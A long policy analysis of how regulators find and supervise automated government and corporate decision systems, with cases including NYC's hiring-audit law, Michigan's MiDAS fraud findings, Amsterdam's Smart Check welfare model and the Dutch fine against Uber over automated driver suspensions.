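The Commissioner's first recommendation would help more. Each agency would name the statute that lets it automate decisions and say whether it uses that power. The Department of Veterans' Affairs already lists its legislation. If every agency did so, a regulator could match automated decisions to legal powers and start by examining any decision with no statute listed.

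The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations supports publication but objects, with some reason, to the combined burden of overlapping disclosure rules. Since February 2025, agencies have also had to publish AI transparency statements. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of these as hard to find or uninformative. One good entry per system would be more useful to a regulator than several vague pages.

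### Privacy policies from 10 December 2026

Another Australian duty starts on 10 December 2026, and it covers companies as well as agencies. In 2024 the Australian Parliament amended the Privacy Act to require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly. The policy must set out:

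- the kinds of personal information the program uses
- the kinds of decisions the program makes alone
- the kinds of decisions to which it contributes substantially and directly.

The distinction between the last two items helps a regulator because it puts the organisation on record. If a bank states that its software only contributes to loan refusals, the regulator can check this by examining what the bank's reviewers do.

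But the bank itself judges whether its software's contribution is substantial enough to mention. The policy also describes only kinds of decisions, so a rejected applicant cannot tell from it what happened in their own case. According to LSJ, a legal journal, committees of lawyers who contributed to a submission on the Commissioner's planned guidance wanted organisations to alert affected people directly and promptly. This seems right, since few people read a privacy policy before applying for a loan and even fewer go back to it after a refusal.

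### New York's hiring law and the missing denominator

New York City's Local Law 144 is a disclosure law that leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion has had to commission an independent audit of it every year. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

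New York City's AI hiring law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretionary decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city defines this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

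Suppose two employers use identical software to score candidates. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, the interview 35 and experience 25. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. The second gives the score 35 per cent, the interview 40 and experience 25, so the law does not apply. A candidate cannot tell which employer the law covers, and neither can the city unless it learns how each one weights its criteria.

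Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators posing as job seekers checked 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The figures don't show how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the definition does not cover it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. Some employers may have completed an audit and kept it private because publishing it seemed riskier. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

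Outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate because only the companies know how many employers had to publish an audit. If the students found every audit, 18 employers published one. The rate could then be anywhere from 4.6 per cent, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100 per cent, if it covered only those 18.

The published audits are also a biased sample of the tools. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and American employment lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool.

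### What the city's enforcer could have checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

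DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The difference is serious, but all 32 companies had already accepted that the law covered them, so even a perfect review of their audits would not have uncovered an employer that used a tool without disclosing it.

DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The lack of evidence means little, because the complaints system lost three quarters of test calls. DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined the two that would have done the most to reveal undisclosed tools, which were to study why it received so few complaints and to create a process for finding unreported violations.

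*Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely uses it. Either way, its position has become stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a commissioner with power to issue subpoenas, a larger budget and a new analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the current priorities.

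A better rule would require every employer that uses scoring software to report it. Employers that believe the law does not apply to them would have to explain why. This would create paperwork for many employers with harmless tools, but the city would know how many tools were in use and could check the explanations, starting with employers that had set the score's weight just below that of the next criterion.

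New York City has the same problem with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on them to declare which AI tools they use.

### The British and Dutch registers

Public registers are meant to put all the entries on automated systems in one place. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on a central website. Each record describes what the tool does, why the organisation uses it and how it affects decisions. The Dutch Algorithm Register also lists each algorithm's category and its status, such as "in use", and has a field for impact assessments.

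| | UK records | Dutch register |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of entries** | 125 by April 2026 | 1,450 on 5 June 2026 |
| **Main coverage** | Central departments and some other public bodies | National bodies and municipalities |
| **Tools included** | Those that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public | High-risk and impactful algorithms, plus others that bodies choose to add |
| **Legal power** | Apparently no dedicated field | A field for the legal basis |

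The British total has grown quickly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, while *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which is unofficial and undated, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies. The Dutch figure comes from Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

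The Dutch Algorithm Register has more than ten times as many entries, but some describe software that only handles administrative work, so the Dutch may not be disclosing ten times as many important systems.

Neither register is complete. In Britain, the minister Ian Murray said in a February 2026 answer that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The duty to publish is government policy, not law. Departments enforce it partly through spending controls, which require a team to promise a record before it receives money for a new tool. That should work for new purchases, but an old system that needs no new money could escape the check.

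The British rules also contain exemptions. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows them where publication could prejudice law enforcement or let people "game" a process. Fraud models that flag claimants are likely to qualify, although claimants have few other ways of learning about them. An entry that only regulators could read would address the concern about gaming.

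Many Dutch municipalities have published nothing in the register. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries, Maastricht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined. A letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, discussed whether registration should become a legal duty and noted that supervisors increasingly use the register. Another letter to the Tweede Kamer reported that the Dutch tax authority had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms and had so far published 35.

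Dutch entries can name a legal basis, which makes them more useful for checking permission, but a blank or vague field is easy to overlook. One "impactful" algorithm in the Algorithm Register, which helps set fees, was in use although the impact assessment field in its entry was empty. A statute that allows a municipality to charge a fee does not necessarily allow a computer to decide who pays it, so the legal basis also needs careful reading. The most useful entry would name the power to make the decision and, separately, any power to automate it. The EU AI Act and Canada's published impact assessments will add sources of information.

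### What a regulator can demand

Once a regulator knows about a system, it can ask for documents, logs, the source code, or a chance to test the software. Each helps the regulator answer a different question about the system's authority to decide, although people often rank source code highest.

| Access | What it can establish about authority | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Which power or exemption the organisation relies on, and who was supposed to decide | Whether practice matched the documents |
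| **Logs** | Which person or program made each decision take effect, and when | Whether that person considered the case |
| **Test access** | What the software does with invented cases, and whether staff can change a result | What an earlier version did to real people |
| **Source code and settings** | Every route by which the software can make a decision take effect | Whether the law allowed it, and which version ran on a given day |

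In the case of the Australian job seekers whose payments were cancelled, a regulator reading the documents would have learned that the statute used the word "may" and that a general clause let computers make decisions. Both would have suggested that the system was lawful. But logs could have shown a cancellation straight after an official recorded a failure, with no entry for a separate decision to cancel.

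With test access, the regulator could have entered Parliament's example of the job seeker who turned up late, then checked whether an official could keep the payment going. Reading the code might have revealed the second route to cancellation, which the Secretary's pause did not cover.

When a regulator examines a public body, logs are probably the best starting point. The regulator can find the user account that approved a decision and check whether the account holder was on the agency's list of delegates on that date. If the account belongs to an employee with no delegation, or to the software itself, the agency must point to some other legal authority. The regulator can make this check without judging whether the decision was correct.

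Source code helps regulators less in establishing who has authority to decide than in checking accuracy or bias, because legal authority does not come from the software. Even with complete access to a language model, a regulator would learn almost nothing about who may refuse a claim. The regulator would learn more from the settings of the surrounding system, such as whether it can send a refusal before an employee approves it.

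Regulators differ in what they can obtain. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order an organisation to supply any information the authority needs and can inspect its premises and equipment. The organisation cannot withhold material on the grounds of trade secrecy. In the United States, NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) cites the researcher Alex Engler's finding that many agencies could not compel companies to keep or hand over data, code, models and documentation. A company with no duty to keep its logs can delete them before a regulator demands them. Many agencies also lacked the technical ability to audit a system.

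*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules for New York's Local Law 144 leave even the auditors it requires to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The employer often can't help, because it rents the tool from a vendor that holds the code and training data. The law places its duties on employers, and the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. A national regulator with power over vendors could ask for their customer lists as well as their code. Those lists would identify employers that use the tool, including those that have never disclosed it.

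## What supervising outcomes can and cannot show

A regulator that has found a system and obtained its records could check whether the system's decisions are right without asking whether it has the authority to make them. The regulator would draw a sample of refusals, decide each one again, and step in if too many were wrong or if one group fared much worse than another. For a system that applies clear rules to known facts, this might catch most of the faults that hurt people.

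### The case for judging results

If a benefits office wrongly refuses 5 per cent of eligible claimants, those people go without money whether an official or a program made the mistake. A regulator that measures wrong refusals can hold officials and programs to the same standard. It doesn't have to judge from log entries whether a reviewer was attentive, and an office gains nothing by paying someone to approve whatever the software produces.

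Judging results also leaves organisations free to choose their methods. A rule on how to test a scoring formula may make little sense once a lender replaces the formula with a language model, but a limit on wrong refusals applies to both. The regulator can also focus more on organisations that are harming people than on those with poor paperwork.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose basing much of AI regulation on outcomes. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. An outcome could be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group without justification. Banks, employers and other companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulator would first have to show the government that its methods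 produce the required outcomes. A private regulator of banks might, for example, require them to let its software sample and audit their transactions automatically.

The proposal responds to two weaknesses in current regulation. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, while industry standards bodies, which have that knowledge, make value judgements that voters never approved. Hadfield and Clark would have elected governments choose the goals and specialists compete to find ways of meeting them. This division is attractive, but a company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one, so a lot would depend on how strictly the government checked results before renewing a regulator's licence.

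When a regulator supervises only outcomes, any decision-maker that meets the target is acceptable, whether human or automated. A government could add "a person makes every refusal" to its list of required outcomes, but checking this would still mean examining the logs and talking to the reviewers.

### How many files must be decided again

Suppose a regulator thinks an agency gets about 5 per cent of its decisions wrong and wants to know the true rate to within one percentage point. The number of randomly chosen files it must decide again is

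n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95 per cent confidence. Here n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 files. At 45 minutes a file, that is nearly 1,400 hours, most of a working year for one person.

The required sample size hardly depends on the caseload, so an agency with 100,000 decisions needs a sample almost as large as one with ten million. However, halving the margin of error to half a percentage point quadruples the sample to about 7,300 files.

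To compare groups, the regulator needs 1,825 files for each group whose error rate it wants to know this precisely, so five age bands require 9,125. If 2 per cent of claimants belong to a minority, a random sample of 1,825 will contain about 37 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be roughly seven percentage points. The agency could be making mistakes about them twice as often as about everyone else, and the sample might well not show it. The regulator can draw extra files from the group, but only if the agency records who belongs to it.

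These figures assume that the checkers who decide the files again are always right. Suppose instead that they make mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, independently of the agency's own mistakes. Of 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The checkers will find 49 of the wrong ones but also dispute 19 of the right ones, so the measured error rate will be 6.8 per cent, more than a third above the true rate of 5 per cent. The problem is worse for discretionary decisions, which often have no single correct result.

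### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Rare events produce another kind of distortion. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 80 per cent of those who do (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Committed fraud | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| **Not flagged** | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
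| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are right, about 14 per cent, even though the system is not malfunctioning. A flagged claimant is 14 times as likely to have committed fraud as one picked at random, but honest claimants are so numerous that wrongly flagging even 5 per cent of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Raising specificity to 99 per cent would cut the false flags to 990 and make about 45 per cent of flags correct.

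If 14 per cent of flagged claims are fraudulent, that rate might be tolerable when an employee checks each flagged claim while payments continue. But if the flag itself counts as a finding of fraud, 86 per cent of the findings are false.

The agency's results would also leave out the 200 fraudsters it missed, because it investigates only the claimants it has flagged. To estimate their number, it would have to investigate a random sample of the 94,250 it did not flag. A sample of 1,000 would find about two fraudsters and investigate about 998 honest people, so an agency has good reasons not to do it.

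### Michigan's fraud findings and the people who never appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), whose flags became findings of fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran "without human backup" from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud.

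After Sander Levin, a member of Congress, took up the matter, the state reviewed the fraud findings in stages. The first results, which the Associated Press (2017) attributes to Levin, covered 22,427 cases. Later figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017).

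| How the agency reached the finding | Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer alone** | First results | 22,427 | 93% |
| **Computer alone** | Complete | 40,195 | 85% |
| **Computer, then an investigator** | Partial | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| **Computer, then an investigator** | Complete | 22,589 | 44% |

People usually quote the 93 per cent error rate from the first 22,427 cases, but the rate then fell to 85 per cent. Chance cannot explain the fall, because if those first cases had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about a third of a percentage point. Either the early cases were unusually bad, or the two counts covered different kinds of case. Both rates are terrible, but a regulator should be wary of an error rate based on whichever files happened to be available first.

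The error rate in the last column is half as high where an investigator was involved. The investigators may be part of the reason, but the cases they received might also have been different from the start. The agency still reversed nearly 10,000 findings that involved an investigator.

Claimants had appealed in only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total. The review covered the cases in which nobody had appealed, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of them. A supervisor who relied on appeals to find errors would have missed those cases.

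The agency's own letters were part of the reason. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time. Complaints and appeals come from people who know about a decision, understand it, and have the time and confidence to object before a deadline. Someone who is ill, has moved house or reads little English is less likely to object in time. Less informative letters also lead to fewer appeals, so an agency can reduce the number of complaints it receives by explaining less.

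The appeals that people did file were still a good warning. Open Minds reports that, according to the auditor, only 8 per cent of them confirmed the fraud. Anyone who read those results in early 2016 would have known roughly what the error rate was, but would have had a very poor idea of how many people were affected.

Outcome data also depends on which outcome somebody checks. According to the August statement, in most of the reversals people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An auditor who checked only whether claimants were overpaid would have passed many of these cases, because the mistake was in the finding of intent. The May statement, which covers only some of the cases investigators had handled, gives a different main cause. In 72 per cent of those reversals the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged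 them over a year, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The two statements cover different batches of cases, so both may be accurate, but the agency itself classified the causes in each.

Levin also objected that running a fully automated system broke federal law, and the reversal rates have no bearing on that objection. It would have been just as strong if MiDAS had been right 99 per cent of the time, though probably nobody would have raised it. The complete figures also arrived two years after the agency stopped letting the computer decide, when it still had more than $20.8 million to refund.

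### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to measure outcomes before it relied on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, though a flag did not reject anyone. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city, which had been unusually open with its documents and code, tested the model and then abandoned it.

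Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect fairly easily.

The training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the wider population. The city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement.

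It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model looked biased against people with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show that the degree of bias depends on the measure used.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
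|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistical parity** | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **False positive share** | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| **False positive rate** | Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| **False discovery rate** | Of those it flags, what share is wrongly flagged? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

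The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures. The last measure showed the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

The measures conflict because a larger share of Dutch applicants was labelled as needing no investigation. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate puts that share at about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others. When those shares differ, a model with equal error rates for both groups will still produce flags that are correct more often for one group than for the other.

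Suppose two groups of 1,000 people submit applications, and 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second make a mistake. If a model catches 80 per cent of the mistakes in both groups and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else, a third of its flags are wrong in the first group (80 of 240) but more than half are wrong in the second (90 of 170). Because the groups make mistakes at different rates, only perfect prediction would give them the same share of mistakes caught, of people wrongly flagged and of flags that are wrong. Nobody can tell from the data whether one group actually made more mistakes or the people who labelled the applications were harder on it.

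The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that an unjustified investigation is the harm and that groups should bear it equally. This choice is defensible, though another council could reasonably have chosen differently. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would rightly give the choice to government, but "no unfair bias" would be far too vague as a required outcome.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished. It then used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something barely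 changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

Outcome supervision worked well in the pilot. Based on its bias analysis, the city had listed "equivalence" in the Algorithm Register as an advantage of the new approach, and three months of live results contradicted this. The city had measured its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men. But the model completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Nobody has a good explanation for why the bias reversed.

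### When the deployer knows it is being tested

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists acknowledged that the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, but they saw no sign of it, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city failed to recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

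Amsterdam had volunteered for scrutiny, but a company facing a fine has a reason to cheat. Research on audit manipulation describes ways it might do so, such as answering the auditor's test cases with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers, or choosing which records to hand over. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A deployer can also influence an audit without lying, for instance by telling staff to take extra care in the month the auditors visit.

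A regulator can make this harder by choosing the sample itself from the log of real decisions, without warning. It could also compare test results with the decisions people actually received. Suppose it resubmits the details of 200 refused applicants and the test system approves 30 of them. Unless the lender can show that its policy or those applicants' data changed in the meantime, the test system is not the one that refused them. The applicants' refusal letters are useful for this comparison because the lender cannot edit them afterwards.

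### Loans that nobody made

Even an honest lender can't report whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications and approves 7,000, and 280 of those borrowers, or 4 per cent, default. Of the 3,000 people it refused, perhaps 1,500 would have repaid, or perhaps 2,700, and its accounts would look the same either way. Its records therefore show the money it lost on bad approvals but not the harm to applicants it should have approved.

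If the lender retrains its model only on borrowers it approved, the mistake can persist. When a model wrongly refuses people with short credit histories, the new data will contain few examples of such people repaying, so retraining won't correct the mistake.

Lenders can look at how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but those applicants are a select group because another lender chose to approve them. A better test is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender approved 150 of its 3,000 refusals this way and 135 repaid, it would have strong evidence that its cut-off was too strict, although the other 15 would have defaulted. A regulator could hardly order this on a large scale, because a loan that someone can't repay also harms the borrower.

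Benefit refusals are easier to check than loan refusals, because no one can observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Eligibility for a benefit depends on facts that already exist, so a reviewer can decide the claim again from the file.

### How the United States supervises lenders

American consumer credit is a useful test of supervision by results, because the rules are mostly the same whether a person or software decides. A lender doesn't need permission to let software refuse an applicant, but it has to give reasons, avoid unlawful discrimination and, if it is a large bank, manage the risks of its models.

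The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that turns someone down to state the specific reasons, either in an "adverse action notice" or on request. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, advised in a circular that this applies even when the lender's algorithm is too complex to explain. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty remains because it comes from the Act, and *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's summary of the regulation that implements the Act, still lists notification of adverse action.

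A denial notice that gives a reason such as "income too low" lets the applicant see if the lender used the wrong income. But the notice does not have to reveal whether a person or a program decided, or that the lender approved other people with the same income.

Finding that kind of unfairness requires comparing groups. Under the "effects test", a practice that looked neutral was unlawful if it put a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender could not justify it, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the test to a 1977 version of the regulation. American lawyers call this disparate impact. The test suits automated systems well because a regulator can measure a model's effects without having to identify an intention in its weights, which would be difficult.

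In April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, arguing that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. The change took effect on 21 July. Fair-lending groups and two analytics firms sued in Washington in May, arguing that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may win there, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

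Other federal agencies have moved the same way. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. Some states are trying to fill the gap. California's legislature has passed a bill to step up fair-lending enforcement, according to Place (2026) in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) explains in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down the rule, which they say pushes them towards taking race into account.

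Amsterdam's experience supports the lenders' point, since the city changed its results for different nationalities by weighting their past cases differently. But a rule against unjustified effects need not require equal results. The test can be whether the lender could have used a less harmful method that predicted repayment equally well.

The change in federal law removes the main legal consequence of statistical disparities. An examiner could still find that a model refuses Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with similar finances, but under the new federal rule that is at most evidence of intent to discriminate, which somebody would still have to prove. Regulators will also lose some of the data. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped the requirement for small-business lenders to report why they refused applications, which it defended as relief from unnecessary costs.

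Bank supervisors have also expected banks to check their models against results. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's predictions with what happened, and "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent and influential enough to get a model changed. Both practices are sensible, but outcomes analysis cannot test a prediction about a refused loan, because nobody observes whether the applicant would have repaid it.

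The new guidance is also narrow in scope. It defines model risk by the potential for adverse financial consequences and does not mention wrongly refused applicants. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as software that only follows fixed rules, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they may still act if poor risk management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reports that the agency has also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

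The OCC has since begun asking about permission as well as results. In November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the federal government's current name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. The first of its six pillars defines the actions a system "is permitted to execute" (OCC, 2026). According to the framework, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This comes close to asking what the software may decide. However, the bank itself grants that authority, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

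### Which of the regulator's questions results can answer

Outcome data is most useful for the last of the four questions a regulator has to ask about permission, which is whether the organisation met the conditions attached to its power or exemption. If a law requires an automated system to be accurate or to treat groups equally, a regulator can hardly check compliance without outcome data. Conditions about how to decide, such as a duty to weigh someone's circumstances, are harder to test from results.

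Results can occasionally show who or what decided. Suppose 1,000 people reach the point where an official may cancel their payment, and all 1,000 lose it. If officials who weighed the circumstances would have spared even 1 per cent, the chance of no exceptions would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost certainly, either nobody weighed the circumstances or the officials applied a policy as rigidly as software would. The inference fails as soon as a few exceptions appear, because officials who approve cancellations without weighing the circumstances can also make a few exceptions at random.

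Payment records can also help establish whether there was a decision at all. If an agency's ledger shows 500 stopped payments but its case files contain only 450 decisions to stop a payment, the other 50 stopped without a recorded decision. A sample drawn from the case files would never include those 50, so a regulator should draw its sample from the people whose payments stopped.

Even an error rate of zero cannot establish that a legal power or an exemption existed. If a regulator decided all 100,000 of an agency's files again and agreed with every result, it would still have to check the statute to find out whether a computer was allowed to produce those results.

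## Penalties and court orders after the harm

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because the company's software had cut drivers off from work with no employee involved. The authority found that the law did not allow the software to make these decisions alone, so it did not need to show that the software had picked the wrong drivers. The conduct had ended about four years before the fine.

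### How Uber's software suspended drivers

Uber's systems tracked how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of what the software treated as fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Suspected fraud led to a temporary suspension. Low customer ratings did too, and a driver whose ratings stayed low could lose the account permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A driver earned nothing through Uber while the account was closed.

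The case began when 171 drivers in France went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The organisation complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Under the GDPR, when a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the investigation. Uber's main establishment is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority investigated and CNIL assisted.

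That one complaint led to three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. The third fine concerned the automated decisions, and the authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

Uber has appealed. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says the authority examined policies "that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now have human review and a chance to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

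The authority set the €825 million fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the legal maximum at 4 per cent of that turnover, or €1.78 billion, and the actual fine at about 1.85 per cent. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which overstates the amount per affected driver because the 126 are only those deactivated on one ground in one year. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and included the fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

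The figure of 126 also counts against Uber, because it averages two or three drivers a week. One employee could have reviewed every case, so Uber could hardly argue that its contracts with drivers required software to decide alone.

### What a nominal reviewer would have changed

The authority based its finding on what CNIL calls "the complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. It therefore had to establish only that no person intervened between the software's conclusion and the account's closure, and that losing the account seriously affected the driver. It never had to judge whether a reviewer had enough time, information or authority.

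If Uber had instead paid someone to click "confirm" on each suspension, the suspensions would still have been unlawful, but that might have been very hard to prove. The authority would have had to show that the review was a token one, using whatever logs remained from as far back as 2018. It could not have tested the reviewers by planting errors, because that works only while a process is still running.

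The dispute over permanent deactivations is partly about whether a person or software made the decision. Uber says people reviewed the deactivations, while the authority found that software made some of them. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that the appeal will show where the courts draw the line between a system that refers a case to a person and one whose recommendation a person merely approves.

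Uber has reportedly defended the fraud suspensions by saying they were usually brief, which concerns the effect on the driver more than who decided. This argument has some merit, because a 20-minute suspension probably doesn't have a "similarly significant" effect, although two weeks without income clearly does. Acting at once also has a practical benefit, since a driver who is cheating passengers can otherwise continue until an employee opens the file. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, nevertheless said a human should have looked at these decisions first. A court might prefer a rule that lets software suspend an account for a few hours, as long as a person then decides whether to reopen it.

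### Eight years from conduct to decision

The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing on the earlier fine. The decision on automated suspensions is dated 17 August 2026.

| Event | Date | Time until the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **First incidents in the case** | 2018 | About 8 years |
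| **Complaint to CNIL** | 2020 | About 6 years |
| **Start of the Dutch investigation** | April 2021 | 5 years and 4 months |
| **Last incidents in the case** | 2022 | About 4 years |

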